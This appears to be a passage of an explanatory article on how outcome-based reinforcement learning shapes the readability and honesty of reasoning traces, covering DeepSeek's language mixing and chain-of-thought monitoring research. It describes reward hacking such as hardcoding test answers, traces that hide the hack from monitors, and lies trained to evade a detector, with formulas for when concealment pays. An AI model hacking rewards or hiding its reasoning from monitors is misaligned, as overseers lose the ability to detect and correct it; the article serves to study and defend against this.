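# How reinforcement learning affects the readability and honesty of AI reasoning traces

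## How reasoning traces are trained and what reading them can show

A reasoning model is a language model that writes out intermediate text, called a reasoning trace or chain of thought, before it answers. On a hard mathematics problem, it may try a method, find a mistake, start over and check the result, sometimes for tens of thousands of words. Developers train models to write traces because the extra text improves results on mathematics, programming and other work with many steps. As a side benefit, people or other AI models can read the trace to look for errors and misconduct.

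The training that makes reasoning traces useful can also make them harder to read or less honest. DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a model the Chinese company DeepSeek described in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), mixed English and Chinese within single traces. In other experiments, models penalized for suspicious reasoning learned to keep cheating without stating their intent in the trace. The evidence is uneven on how often these problems occur, why they occur, and whether they occur in the largest models.

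### Training on outcomes

A language model begins with pretraining, in which it learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) across trillions of tokens of text. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (Wang, Ramnath and colleagues, 2024) describes the steps that usually follow. Developers fine-tune the model on example answers. They may then train it on human preferences. People compare pairs of answers, a second model learns to predict their choices, and the language model learns to produce answers that the second model scores highly. The training signal is more reliable for mathematics and code, because a program can check whether the answer matches the known one or whether the code passes its tests. A reward that depends only on the result of such a check is called an outcome reward.

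DeepSeek uses a method called group relative policy optimization, which its researchers introduced in *DeepSeekMath* (2024). For each question the current model writes a group of attempts, each one a trace followed by an answer. For R1-Zero the group had 16. A program then scores every attempt. R1-Zero earned reward for a correct answer and, with equal weight, for placing its reasoning between a pair of tags; what stood between the tags had no effect on the score. The algorithm next compares each attempt with its group:

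A_i = (r_i − mean(r)) / std(r)

Here r_i is the reward of attempt i, mean(r) and std(r) are the average and standard deviation of the group's rewards, and A_i is the attempt's advantage.

Suppose four attempts earn rewards of 1, 1, 0 and 0. The mean is 0.5 and every reward is 0.5 away from it, so the standard deviation is also 0.5 and the advantages are +1, +1, −1 and −1. Training adjusts the model's parameters to make the tokens of the two successful attempts more probable in their contexts and the tokens of the failed ones less probable. A clipping rule limits how much one batch can change these probabilities. The updated model then writes new attempts, and the cycle repeats. Over R1-Zero's training run, accuracy on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%.

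A success gets a larger advantage when successes are rare. If one attempt in 16 succeeds, its advantage is about +3.9 and each failure gets about −0.26. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains that the standard deviation shrinks when nearly all attempts succeed or nearly all fail, and dividing by a small number makes the advantage large. If all attempts earn the same reward, every deviation from the mean is zero and the model learns nothing from the comparison.

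*DeepSeekMath* calculates one advantage for each attempt and assigns it to every token, so training reinforces a successful attempt's decisive step, its abandoned detour and any stray word of Chinese equally. *Outcome-Grounded Advantage Reshaping for Fine-Grained Credit Assignment in Mathematical Reasoning* (2026) identifies this as a source of noise in the training signal. Much of the noise cancels over many attempts, because a habit that appears equally often in both successes and failures is reinforced in the successes and discouraged in the failures. But a habit that appears more often in successes is reinforced even if it doesn't cause them. The formula has no term for whether a habit causes success or merely accompanies it, and no term for readability.

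One part of the objective does hold the text in place. Training usually includes a penalty for drifting away from a reference model, typically the model as it stood before reinforcement learning. In the form that Wang and colleagues give, training maximizes

average reward − β × KL(trained model ‖ reference model)

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how much two probability distributions differ. To compute it, researchers divide the probability of a response under the trained model, which wrote it, by its probability under the reference model, take the logarithm, and average over many such responses. The result is zero when both models assign the same probabilities, and it grows as the trained model favors text that the reference model would seldom write. Because the reference model learned from human writing, a strong KL penalty should tend to keep traces in ordinary language.

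The strength of the KL penalty depends on its coefficient, β. *DeepSeekMath* set β to 0.04, and DeepSeek used 0.001 for R1-Zero. At 0.001, a response that training has made 100 times more probable incurs a penalty of about 0.005, compared with a reward of 1 for a correct answer. DeepSeek also replaced the reference model with the latest version of the trained model every 400 steps in a run of 10,400 steps. Each replacement reset the point from which the penalty was measured, so traces could move far from ordinary prose in small steps that each incurred little penalty.

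### Legibility, faithfulness and monitorability

Suppose a developer asks a model for a function that counts the working days between two dates, excluding public holidays. The grader runs three tests, and the model can see the test file. The model submits a function that recognizes the three pairs of dates in the tests and returns the expected answers of 5, 21 and 0. The function earns full reward, although it is useless for any other dates. This is reward hacking, earning reward through a flaw in the grading instead of doing the task. Any of the following invented traces could come before this submission.

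| Trace | Invented text | Legibility | Faithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open | "The holiday rules are fiddly. The tests only check three pairs of dates, so I'll return 5, 21 and 0 for those and skip the calendar." | High | High |
| Mixed-language | "Holiday 规则 messy. 测试 only 3 pairs, 直接 return 5, 21, 0, skip calendar." | Low | High |
| Misleading | "I'll count the days, remove weekends, then subtract public holidays. Using a proper calendar keeps this correct for any dates." | High | Low |

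Legibility is how easily a person or another model can follow a trace. Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues (2025), in *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, grade it from 0 to 4. A trace that mixes languages gets a 2, and one written entirely in a different language from the question gets a 0. They separately grade coverage, which is whether the trace contains all the reasoning the answer required. A trace can fail on legibility and still get full marks for coverage, and the mixed-language trace above comes close to doing so. A reader who doesn't know Chinese won't understand the words for "rules", "tests" and "directly", but the whole plan is there and a translation recovers it. The misleading trace would get a 4 for legibility, because the scale doesn't measure whether the reasoning is correct or related to the output.

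Faithfulness is the extent to which a trace reflects what actually produced the answer. Emmons and colleagues point out that researchers cannot yet interpret a model's internal computation well enough to compare it with the trace. Researchers therefore test faithfulness indirectly. A common test adds a hint to a question, selects the cases where the hint changes the answer, and checks whether the trace acknowledges the hint. Other tests edit the trace and check whether the answer changes.

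Monitorability concerns what an overseer can find out about a model, rather than the model's inner workings. The *Technical primer* (2026) from the AI Security Institute, the British government's AI testing body, defines it as how well people can tell what a system is doing, and whether it is working as intended, from its actions, outputs and other available evidence. The trace is one piece of that evidence. A monitor is a model or person that examines the trace, the actions or both to flag misconduct, and how monitorable a system is depends on the monitor. For example, a bilingual monitor would catch the hack in the mixed-language trace as easily as in the open one.

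Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026) make the dependence precise in *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory*. They define a trace monitor as a rule that takes the prompt and the trace and predicts some property of the output, such as whether the code cheats. An output monitor takes the prompt and the output instead. A trace monitor can fall short of the best possible one in two ways. It may misread the trace and so mispredict the output, which they call the information gap. Or it may predict the output correctly but misjudge whether that output counts as cheating, which they call elicitation error. A monitor that can't read Chinese has an information gap that a better reader would close. No monitor could do much with the misleading trace alone, because it contains no sign of the hack. A monitor that read the submitted code would immediately see the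 three stored answers.

*Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2026) gives two cases against treating evidence for one of these properties as evidence for another. Both come from a 14-billion-parameter DeepSeek model. When the model analyzed code for security flaws, the researchers suppressed an internal signal associated with identifying a vulnerability. The verdict changed in 15 of 59 cases, compared with 5 to 11 when they suppressed random signals. This is modest evidence that the stated step contributed to the answer. But a jury of three OpenAI models graded only 42% of the analyses correctly, even though it had the code, the trace, the answer and a reference answer. Giving every analysis the most common grade would have been correct 53% of the time. In one case the jury accepted a fluent account of a buffer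 overflow that could not occur.

In the other case, by contrast, Li and colleagues added a false expert endorsement to multiple-choice questions, and a monitor correctly sorted all 22 test cases by whether the model had switched to the endorsed answer. A rule that used only the final answer did just as well. The monitor's perfect score therefore doesn't show whether the traces were faithful, or even whether they helped.

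Obfuscation is a learned change that makes a trace look harmless while the misconduct continues. In the working-days example, the model's traces became obfuscated if it wrote the open trace early in training and the misleading one later, while submitting the same stored answers throughout. The term doesn't imply that the model planned to deceive, since training may have favored one kind of text over the other.

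### Measuring a monitor

Two rates describe how well a monitor performs. Recall, or the true positive rate, is the share of misconduct that the monitor flags. The false-positive rate is the share of harmless cases that it flags. If 20 of 1,000 coding attempts are hacks, a monitor that flags 15 of the hacks and 49 of the 980 honest attempts has a recall of 75% and a false-positive rate of 5%. Even so, more than three quarters of its 64 alarms are false, because honest attempts are so much more common than hacks.

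A monitor can achieve a perfect score on either rate alone by flagging everything or nothing. Yan and Hewitt (2026), in *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, therefore use scores that combine the two. One of them multiplies recall by the share of harmless cases that the monitor correctly leaves unflagged, so flagging everything or nothing scores zero. The main weakness in their experiments was low recall. After training with flawed rewards, models hacked freely, and the monitor flagged only 18% of the hacks on average. How many false alarms are tolerable depends on how much work each alarm creates. Frequent false alarms may be acceptable if the developer can easily have the model try again, but not if each one takes an engineer an afternoon to handle.

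### An opportunity, and why it may not last

Many safety researchers value readable traces because little else shows them what a model is doing before it acts. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025), whose contributors include researchers at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and the AI Security Institute, is the standard statement of this case. It gives two reasons to expect traces to be informative. On hard tasks a model needs to write its reasoning down, and on easier ones it often does so anyway. The paper also points out that outcome training puts direct pressure on a model's answer to look good, but not on its trace. The trace can therefore contain things that training discourages in the answer, including an intention to cheat, and models have written "Let's hack" before cheating.

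Models have to write out long reasoning because of their architecture. Nearly all frontier models are transformers, which pass each token through a fixed stack of layers. Information moves up the stack and can return to the bottom only when the model writes a token and reads it back in. A chain of dependent steps too long for the stack must therefore pass through the text. The *Issue Brief* (2026) from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, extends this point to mixture-of-experts models, which use only a selected part of their parameters for each token. Like dense models, which use all their parameters, they cannot carry out long sequences of reasoning without the trace.

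This is not a guarantee because, as Korbak and colleagues acknowledge, the text could come to mean something other than what it appears to mean, the model could leave the incriminating part of its reasoning unwritten, and some dangerous actions may need little reasoning at all. A trace that shows nothing suspicious on an easy task is therefore poor evidence of safety. Monitoring may also be getting harder. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) reports that many of the properties that make monitoring possible weakened in the frontier models tested between May and December 2026, some faster than the researchers had anticipated.

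Korbak and colleagues call monitorability fragile largely because training can affect the trace in several ways. Rewarding only the outcome leaves the trace unscored, but still makes whatever patterns accompany success more common, whether or not they are legible. Rewarding how the final answer looks, such as whether a human rater would like it, can also change the trace, an effect called spillover, because the same parameters produce both. The most direct way is to reward the trace itself, for example for being short, using valid steps or containing nothing offensive.

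DeepSeek used all of these in training its two models, R1-Zero and its successor, R1. It rewarded R1-Zero for correct answers and for using the tags. For R1, it judged helpfulness on the final summary only, expressly to limit interference with the reasoning. But it judged harmlessness on the whole response, including the trace, and added a reward for keeping the trace in one language. A developer can also put pressure on the trace without including it in any reward. If engineers read traces to find reward hacks, fix the ones they find and train again, the remaining hacks will tend to be those that the traces don't reveal.

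The Frontier Model Forum advises developers, other things being equal, not to train traces to "look nice". Neither the Forum nor Korbak and colleagues want an outright ban on training traces, because rewarding sound reasoning step by step might improve safety more than the loss of monitorability reduces it.

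## Theoretical reasons why a reward changes what a trace says

### What an outcome reward leaves open

An outcome reward is the same for every trace that ends in the same answer, whether or not the trace is readable. Korbak and colleagues compare the trace to a network's internal activations, because outcome training shapes both only through their contribution to the answer. In earlier post-training, people wrote or judged nearly all the data, which favored text that people could follow. Under outcome training, only the KL penalty and what the model learned in pretraining keep a trace close to ordinary language.

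A short formula shows how firmly they hold it. When training maximizes average reward minus β times the KL divergence, the best possible model is

π*(x) = π₀(x) × exp(r(x)/β) / Z

Here x is a complete response, π₀(x) is its probability under the reference model, r(x) is its reward, and Z is a constant that makes the probabilities add up to one. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) sets out this result, and *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) proves the version with β. Training multiplies the probability of each response by a factor that depends only on its reward. Two correct responses get the same factor, so their relative probability stays the same. If the reference model writes 99 correct solutions in English for every correct one in mixed languages, the theory predicts that the ideal trained model will too, however small β is.

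When training rewards correct answers and penalizes departures from the original model, theory predicts that traces will drift toward whichever way of writing succeeds more often. Suppose a model solves a problem 50% of the time when it reasons in English and 60% of the time when it mixes languages, that it starts out mixing in 1% of its traces, and that training can change only how often it mixes. In the ideal trained model, the odds of mixing are then exp(0.1/β) times the starting odds, where β is the weight of the penalty. At the β of 0.04 used in *DeepSeekMath*, the factor is about 12 and mixing rises to 11% of traces. R1-Zero's β of 0.001 makes the penalty so weak that the factor is exp(100), and the ideal model would mix languages in practically every trace.

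Real training runs stop well short of this ideal, and there is reason to expect models to stay close to where they began. Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, trained a 3-billion-parameter model with a pass-or-fail reward and no KL penalty. It moved much less from its starting point than models that reached similar accuracy by imitating example answers. They argue that this is because reinforcement learning works on the model's own attempts, so it can only reweight text that the model already had some chance of writing. It tends to find the nearest of the many solutions to a task, which they prove in a simplified setting. But the nearest solution is in ordinary language only if ordinary language solves the task as well as the alternatives do.

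Many developers have dropped the KL penalty. *DAPO* (2025), an open training recipe, omits it on the grounds that a model learning to write long traces will move far from its starting point anyway. *100 Days After DeepSeek-R1* (2025) lists four more projects that omit it and two that keep it. It describes a test by the developers of Skywork-OR1 in which the penalty held the model so close to the reference model that the trained model's mathematics score stopped improving. *Scaling Up RL* (2025) keeps the penalty for stability but periodically replaces the reference model, as DeepSeek did.

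Even a tight limit on divergence from the base model can allow a conspicuous change. In *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (2024), a model playing a teacher learned to send empty replies while its total divergence stayed within 10. That limit lets a model always do something the base model would do in only one conversation in 22,000, since exp(10) is about 22,000. The empty replies were no less frequent when the same limit applied to a longer chat. A plausible reason is that after a few empty replies the base model also predicts more of them, so continuing adds almost no divergence. A trace that has slipped into an odd style could continue in it for the same reason.

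An outcome reward influences a trace least when the model doesn't need the trace. Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, trained a 3-billion-parameter model on 40 reasoning tasks. They cut each trace short at successive points and checked whether the model's answer changed. After training, the answer depended less on the trace in 19 of the tasks. In 17, it became harder for a second model to settle on an answer from the trace without seeing the question. On tasks where both measures ended low, a model trained to answer without a trace did about as well or better. Both measures rose reliably only on tasks where accuracy improved by more than 50 points, and traces that were informative at the start of training tended to remain so.

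The effect can also be small. *Aligning Thoughts with Answers* (2026) examined a model rewarded only for drawing a box around the right object in an image. The share of correct boxes for which the model named the wrong kind of object rose from 6.5% to 7.9%. Outcome training also doesn't always make traces less informative. Xiong, Chen and Lakkaraju (2026) found that monitorability sometimes improves early in training, depending on how diverse the training data are and whether they include instruction-following examples. Gains in reasoning ability did not predict gains in monitorability.

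### When a penalty favors silence

A penalty on the trace makes the reward depend on what the trace says. In a hypothetical coding task with a flawed grader, an honest attempt passes 40% of the time and a hack always passes. A monitor flags the hack 90% of the time if the model plans it openly in its trace, and 10% of the time if the model leaves the plan out. Each flag subtracts 1 point from the reward. Assume for now that the monitor never flags honest work.

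| Approach | Average outcome reward | Average penalty | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest attempt | 0.4 | 0 | 0.4 |
| Open hack | 1 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Silent hack | 1 | 0.1 | 0.9 |

Without the penalty, the open and silent hacks both earn 1, and a model that usually thinks aloud will hack openly. The penalty makes the open hack the worst choice and the silent hack the best, so the model keeps cheating but its trace no longer shows it. If honest attempts earn 0.95 instead of 0.4, the same penalty makes an honest attempt the best choice.

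In general, honesty wins when

h > s − λf

where h is the average reward for honest work, s is the average outcome reward for a silent hack, f is the chance that the monitor flags it, and λ is the size of the penalty. A developer can raise h by giving the model tasks it is able to do. A monitor that reads the submitted code as well as the trace raises f, and once f passes 60% honesty wins even at 0.4. If the hack takes planning, s falls when the model leaves the plan unwritten. A hack that worked only 30% of the time without a written plan would total 0.2, and honesty would win again.

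Raising the penalty λ above 6 also gives honesty the highest expected reward, provided the monitor never flags honest work. Real monitors do flag some honest work, but if this one flags 5% of honest attempts, a penalty above 12 is still enough. If it flags honest attempts as often as silent hacks, no penalty is large enough.

A further problem is that f has to describe the hacks a model can learn, which may be harder to detect than the ones it writes today. Cundy and Gleave (2025), in *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion*, trained models with very similar rewards: 2 for a lie that a detector missed, 1 for the truth and −1 for a lie that it caught. The detector used the model's internal activations. In one example, a finance chief asks an app's AI assistant whether anything unusual has happened, and the assistant can admit or deny that the app recommended unsuitable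 content to children.

With those rewards, lying earns 2 − 3f on average, where f is the fraction of lies the detector catches, so telling the truth earns more whenever the detector catches more than a third of lies. But models trained with group relative policy optimization lied in over 85% of responses when the detector caught fewer than about 70% of the lies in the original data. They had learned to phrase lies in ways that the detector missed, so its recall on the original lies no longer applied to the new ones. With a sufficiently accurate detector, the models became honest.

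Exploration and the KL penalty also affected how often models lied. A method that learns from fixed pairs of responses, without trying out new ones, kept lying below 25% at realistic detection rates. With a detector that caught about 70% of lies, training with a KL coefficient (β) below 0.05 led to undetected lies about 90% of the time, and lying fell toward zero as β rose.

The formula for the ideal model suggests why. In the coding example, the silent hack earns 0.5 more reward than honest work, so training multiplies the odds of the hack relative to honest work by exp(0.5/β), which is about 150 at a β of 0.1 and 22,000 at 0.05. If the reference model works honestly a thousand times as often as it hacks silently, the hack remains less common than honest work at a β of 0.1 but becomes more common at 0.05. The KL penalty also kept the prose fluent in Cundy and Gleave's experiments, where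 every response filled in the same stilted template when β was only 0.001. Because they trained and judged answers, their results are direct evidence about the incentive but only indirect evidence about traces.

When a monitor flags fewer traces after a penalty is introduced, the model may have become more honest or may only have stopped revealing its hacks. Zhou and Tao (2026), in *A Near-Zero Monitor Readout Is Not Evidence of Behavioral Control*, penalized an 8-billion-parameter model for settling on its final code early in the trace, because the usual hack was to copy the expected result of a visible test, which requires no reasoning. All six runs ended with a median suspicion score of zero, but the share of responses that hacked ranged from 9% to 94%. Runs that differed only in their random seed fell at both ends of that range. In one of the worst runs, all 128 sampled traces opened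 with the same remark about reading the tests carefully, which delayed the copied answer. Only tests hidden from the model showed which runs hacked more.

A developer can also use a monitor without training against it. *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* describes an argument by the AI safety researcher Matt MacDermott. Suppose 10% of training methods produce an aligned model, and a test passes 90% of aligned models and 10% of misaligned ones. If the developer discards every model that fails, half of the remaining models will be aligned. If the developer instead trains models to pass the test, the share of aligned models could stay at 10%, because the models may learn to get around the test.

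### Aligned, orthogonal and conflicting rewards

Kaufmann, Lindner and colleagues (2026) turn this reasoning into a general prediction in *Aligned, Orthogonal or In-Conflict*. They split the training reward into two terms:

total reward = R(output) + R(trace)

The classification depends on whether the trace reward falls or rises when the trace openly describes whatever earns the output reward. The terms are in conflict if it falls, as it does when the trace describes a hack and the developer penalizes suspicious reasoning. They are aligned if it rises, as when a developer rewards a model for writing out intermediate results that the answer requires. They are orthogonal if the trace reward depends on something unrelated, such as the format of the trace. Kaufmann and colleagues predict that training will reduce monitorability when the terms conflict, improve it when they are aligned and leave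 it unchanged when they are orthogonal.

To test this, they classified a set of training environments in advance, trained language models in them and measured monitorability afterwards. The abstract, which *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* quotes, reports that the experiments support the framework. Its two specific findings are that conflicting rewards reduced monitorability and that models had difficulty optimizing them. The tests included short Python exercises. Zhou and Tao cite the work as evidence that conflicting rewards can preserve unwanted behavior while suppressing discussion of it. The difficulty of optimizing conflicting rewards is mildly reassuring, since a model may never find the hack that would earn the most reward while staying out of the trace. More training or a weaker KL penalty could remove that protection.

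The framework explains why rewarding readable prose might be safer than penalizing talk of cheating. *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* suggests that legibility is roughly orthogonal to most output rewards. This has to be checked case by case, because a reward for using one language conflicts with the output reward if mixing languages helps the model reach correct answers. Korbak and colleagues warn that even a length penalty, which looks neutral, might lead a model to skip important steps.

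Whether two rewards conflict also depends on the task and on what the model can do. In the coding example, the same penalty favors concealment when honest work earns 0.4 and honesty when honest work earns 0.95. To classify a reward before training, a developer must therefore know which behavior will earn the most. This is a serious limitation for reward hacking, because the most important hacks are often unanticipated.

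### Reasoning that has to be written down

Training favors the silent hack in the coding example because the hack works without a written plan. A transformer can do only so much computation before it has to write something down. In *Outcome-Based RL Provably Leads Transformers to Reason*, Ran-Milo, Alexander and colleagues (2026) prove this limit for a simple task. The model receives a starting point and the links of two chains in arbitrary order, and must name the last point of the chain that contains the starting point. Under standard assumptions in complexity theory, any transformer of fixed depth is unable to reliably solve some versions of this task in a single step. But a one-layer transformer can solve them if it writes the intermediate points.

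Emmons, Jenner and colleagues (2025) apply the same idea to monitoring in *When Chain of Thought Is Necessary, Language Models Struggle to Evade Monitors*. They argue that earlier demonstrations of misleading traces used questions the model could answer without a trace, so the text only justified an answer already reached. When misconduct requires written reasoning, a model that leaves the reasoning out should fail at the misconduct, which lowers s in the inequality above. Bürger, Komorowski and colleagues (2026) report in *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary* that monitoring was perfect or nearly so in Emmons and colleagues' experiments on such tasks.

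Bürger and colleagues object that a task can require a trace even though the part a monitor is looking for does not. A model diagnosing a patient might need to write out the conversion of laboratory values into familiar units, and then take the patient's age into account without a word. They distinguish four levels of necessity:

- At level 0, the model may be able to reach the answer without a trace.
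- At level 1, it needs the trace to reach the answer.
- At level 2, it also needs the trace to process the property that the monitor is looking for, such as the influence of age.
- At level 3, processing that property takes several consecutive steps devoted mainly to it.

They tested the middle levels on a thyroid diagnosis task with an 8-billion-parameter model. They kept only cases in which the model gave the correct diagnosis less than 1% of the time when made to answer immediately. They then removed one fact about the patient and measured how far accuracy fell. If a model is right 50% of the time with the fact and 40% without it, the fact must have influenced at least a fifth of the correct answers. By this measure, the patient's sex influenced at least 19% of correct answers, and a note about a query on thyroxine, a thyroid hormone, influenced at least 24%. The traces almost never presented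 either fact as a reason.

Next they tested whether the model factored in these facts only at the end. They took traces written without the fact and inserted it at the point where the answer had settled. This reproduced only 7% of the effect of sex and 14% of the effect of the thyroxine note, so most of the influence had worked through the written reasoning without appearing in it. The result weakens any general claim that necessary traces are monitorable, although the behavior was harmless and the largest model they tested had 31 billion parameters. Bürger and colleagues expect monitoring to become reliable at level 3 when the number of steps is large enough. An elaborate sabotage plan might meet that condition, but a passing decision to copy a test's expected output would not.

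Even when a model has to write down its reasoning, the result may not be readable. Ran-Milo and colleagues show that a model can earn nearly full reward on the chain task with a trace that goes straight to the end of the chain, or with one that first moves back and forth along it for an arbitrarily long time. They prove that training finds the direct route if the data include enough short, easy examples. This is encouraging for outcome rewards, but their model could write only the names of points on the chains, so it could not develop a private notation.

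A language model can use any word in its vocabulary, and Korbak and colleagues rely on habits from pretraining to keep those words to their usual meanings. A large amount of outcome training with a weak KL penalty might erode those habits, which is one possible source of the strange vocabulary in some released models. The argument from necessity also applies to fewer tasks as models learn to do harder ones without writing anything down.

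## DeepSeek's report of language mixing and tests of its cause and cost

DeepSeek's R1-Zero, released in January 2025, is the best-known case of a model whose reasoning traces became hard to read under outcome rewards. It is a mixture-of-experts model that uses 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters for each token. DeepSeek trained the base model using only accuracy and format rewards. It skipped the usual fine-tuning on example answers because it suspected that human ways of reasoning would limit what the model could discover.

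R1-Zero solved 86.7% of the 2024 AIME problems when DeepSeek took the most common answer from several attempts. It also outperformed about 80% of human competitors on the programming site Codeforces. But *DeepSeek-R1* reports that the model's traces were hard to read and occasionally mixed languages, though the paper gives no rate. *Nature* later published a version titled *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*. In its supplement, DeepSeek suggested that the mixing might come from the base model's training data, which were mostly in Chinese and English.

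### How DeepSeek made R1 more readable

DeepSeek built R1 to fix these problems, mainly for its product's users, who find a trace easier to follow when it stays in one language and sounds like a person thinking aloud. It sampled several R1-Zero traces for each of thousands of problems and kept those with correct answers and a readable format. Annotators rewrote some of them in a conversational style, a language model rewrote more in the same style, and people checked the results. To remove language mixing, DeepSeek had its earlier chat model, V3, translate the reasoning into the language of the question. It trained the base model on these examples before starting reinforcement learning. Later, DeepSeek collected about 600,000 more reasoning examples from the partly trained model, leaving out traces with mixed languages, long paragraphs or blocks of code.

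DeepSeek therefore partly designed the style of R1's traces. R1 often writes "I", whereas R1-Zero tended to use "we" or no pronoun. DeepSeek acknowledged that this style may lead users to trust the model more than they should.

During reinforcement learning, DeepSeek also added a language-consistency reward:

R_language = words in the target language / all words in the trace

A 1,000-word trace with 50 words in another language receives a language-consistency reward of 0.95. A correct answer adds 1, so mixing at that rate still increases the expected total reward if it raises the chance of a correct answer by more than 5 percentage points.

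The language reward has the strongest effect when all the attempts in a group are correct or all are wrong, as happens on problems that the model always solves or never solves. The attempts then differ only in the language term, so even a small difference becomes a full-sized advantage. If two correct traces score 1.00 for language and two score 0.98, their advantages are +1 and −1, the same as for right and wrong answers in a mixed group.

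### The test behind the "cost of readability"

DeepSeek reported that the language-consistency reward slightly reduced performance. The remark appears in the middle of its account of training R1, so readers can easily take it as a finding about R1, and others have cited it that way. Li, Xin and colleagues (2025) write in *The Impact of Language Mixing on Bilingual LLM Reasoning* that discouraging mixing in DeepSeek-R1 degraded accuracy, and they take this as a sign that mixing may help.

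DeepSeek ran the test on a much smaller model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, a dense model with 7 billion parameters that had learned to reason from DeepSeek's training examples. DeepSeek trained it with reinforcement learning for about 5,000 steps, once with the language reward and once without. Language consistency gradually fell without the reward and stayed stable with it. With the reward, performance was comparable in mathematics and slightly worse in coding. The plot's consistency axis runs only from 0.86 to 1.00, which suggests that most words stayed in the target language even without the reward.

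A slight loss on one of two benchmarks is weak evidence of a real drop in performance, and DeepSeek gave no margin of error. Scores can differ by several points by chance. In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026) fine-tuned one model three times on the same data, changing only the random seed, and the three runs scored 76.2, 68.7 and 76.4.

DeepSeek published no such comparison for R1. Comparing R1 with R1-Zero doesn't isolate the effect of the language reward, because the two models differ in many other ways. R1 scored slightly higher than R1-Zero on AIME (79.8% against 77.9%), much higher on Codeforces, and lower on a set of graduate-level science questions (71.5% against 75.8%).

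### Whether outcome training causes the mixing

Li and colleagues counted switches between English and Chinese in models at different stages of training. They used 500 mathematics problems at high-school and early undergraduate level, each in both languages.

| Model | Last main stage of training | Chinese problems with at least one switch |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | Pretraining | 14.8% |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | Example answers and human preferences | 8.8% |
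| QwQ-32B-Preview | Outcome rewards | 77.4% |
| QwQ-32B | Outcome rewards | 29.2% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | Example answers and human preferences | 8.4% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Zero | Outcome rewards | 10.9% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Outcome and other rewards, including language consistency | 27.1% |

None of these models switched languages in more than 0.6% of the English versions of the problems. The results on the Chinese versions fit the theory that training on human-written answers suppresses mixing and outcome training lets it return. Li and colleagues call their conclusion preliminary because the models also differ in other ways.

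Surprisingly, R1-Zero switched languages in fewer problems than R1, which DeepSeek had trained not to mix them. Li and colleagues suggest that their decoding method may be responsible. They had each model always choose its most probable next token, which would hide switches that occur only occasionally under random sampling. R1-Zero did write a larger share of its tokens in the other language, 0.82% against 0.38% for R1. Under DeepSeek's formula, a trace with 0.38% of its words in another language would score about 0.996 out of 1, so removing the last few English terms would barely raise the reward.

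Experiments that follow one model through training are better evidence of cause. In *Cross-lingual Collapse*, Park, Kim and colleagues (2025) translated grade-school arithmetic problems into Chinese, Korean and Ukrainian, trained small models on them with group relative policy optimization, and measured how much of each trace stayed in the language of the question. The table shows two of their models, Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen-2.5-1.5B, before and after training.

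| Language | Model | Accuracy | Words in that language |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese | Llama | 62.0% → 69.4% | 95.5% → 94.1% |
| Chinese | Qwen | 62.1% → 63.4% | 92.3% → 92.9% |
| Korean | Llama | 46.8% → 61.3% | 90.5% → 82.4% |
| Korean | Qwen | 38.7% → 42.2% | 98.5% → 96.1% |
| Ukrainian | Llama | 53.8% → 70.9% | 97.9% → 0.3% |
| Ukrainian | Qwen | 34.8% → 39.7% | 98.8% → 99.3% |

Between training steps 100 and 250, Llama switched from Ukrainian to English and its accuracy rose sharply. Park and colleagues conclude that training pushes models toward the language that dominated their pretraining, and more strongly when the question is in a rarer language.

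Qwen, however, kept writing in Ukrainian, although switching to English would have helped it even more. After training it solved 75.4% of the problems in English and 39.7% in Ukrainian. Perhaps Qwen answered Ukrainian questions in English so rarely that training had few correct English answers to reinforce.

Harder problems seem to encourage language switching. When Park and colleagues added harder math problems to Qwen's Korean training, the share of Korean words on the arithmetic test ended at 14.5%, compared with 94.3% after training on arithmetic alone. The run with harder problems was also twice as long, which may account for part of the difference.

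Li and colleagues looked for the mechanism behind language mixing in checkpoints of a 1.5-billion-parameter model trained on outcome rewards. The share of its responses that mixed languages rose from 25% at the start to 100% by step 1,800. At the first four checkpoints, mixed responses received higher average rewards than the others (0.44 against 0.28 at the start), which is enough for mixing to spread. But at step 1,200 they received slightly lower rewards, and the percentages are consistent with a sample of only 64 responses per checkpoint. The 25% starting rate is also hard to explain, because the problems were in English and Li and colleagues found no mixing on English problems in two larger models that, like this one, had learned from R1's examples.

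A 2026 experiment on a larger model found no language drift. Kirouane and Petrocheilos fine-tuned a mixture-of-experts model from the Qwen family, with 36 billion parameters and about 4 billion in use for each token, to reason in the language of the question. They then trained it with rewards for correct answers, format and finishing within a length limit, with no KL penalty and nothing to keep the trace in that language. About 98% of traces on Greek questions were in Greek both before and after this training. A second run that rewarded language consistency also ended at 98%, and both runs scored 77.2 on the Greek benchmark.

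This result shows that outcome rewards don't always degrade the language of a trace, although the test was mild, with 2,000 prompts, one run for each reward and a method that trains only small added components of the model. Kirouane and Petrocheilos also cite earlier work on small dense models in which training for accuracy alone reduced language consistency to zero, and a language reward restored it without lowering accuracy. But Park and colleagues report that the language reward lowered accuracy by about 5 to 10 percentage points.

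### How models get around a language reward

Some developers now use stricter language rewards than DeepSeek's. In *R3S* (2026), a program checks the language of the trace and the answer. A correct answer earns 1 if both are in the target language and otherwise 0. A wrong answer in the right language and format earns 0.1, more than a correct answer reached in the wrong language.

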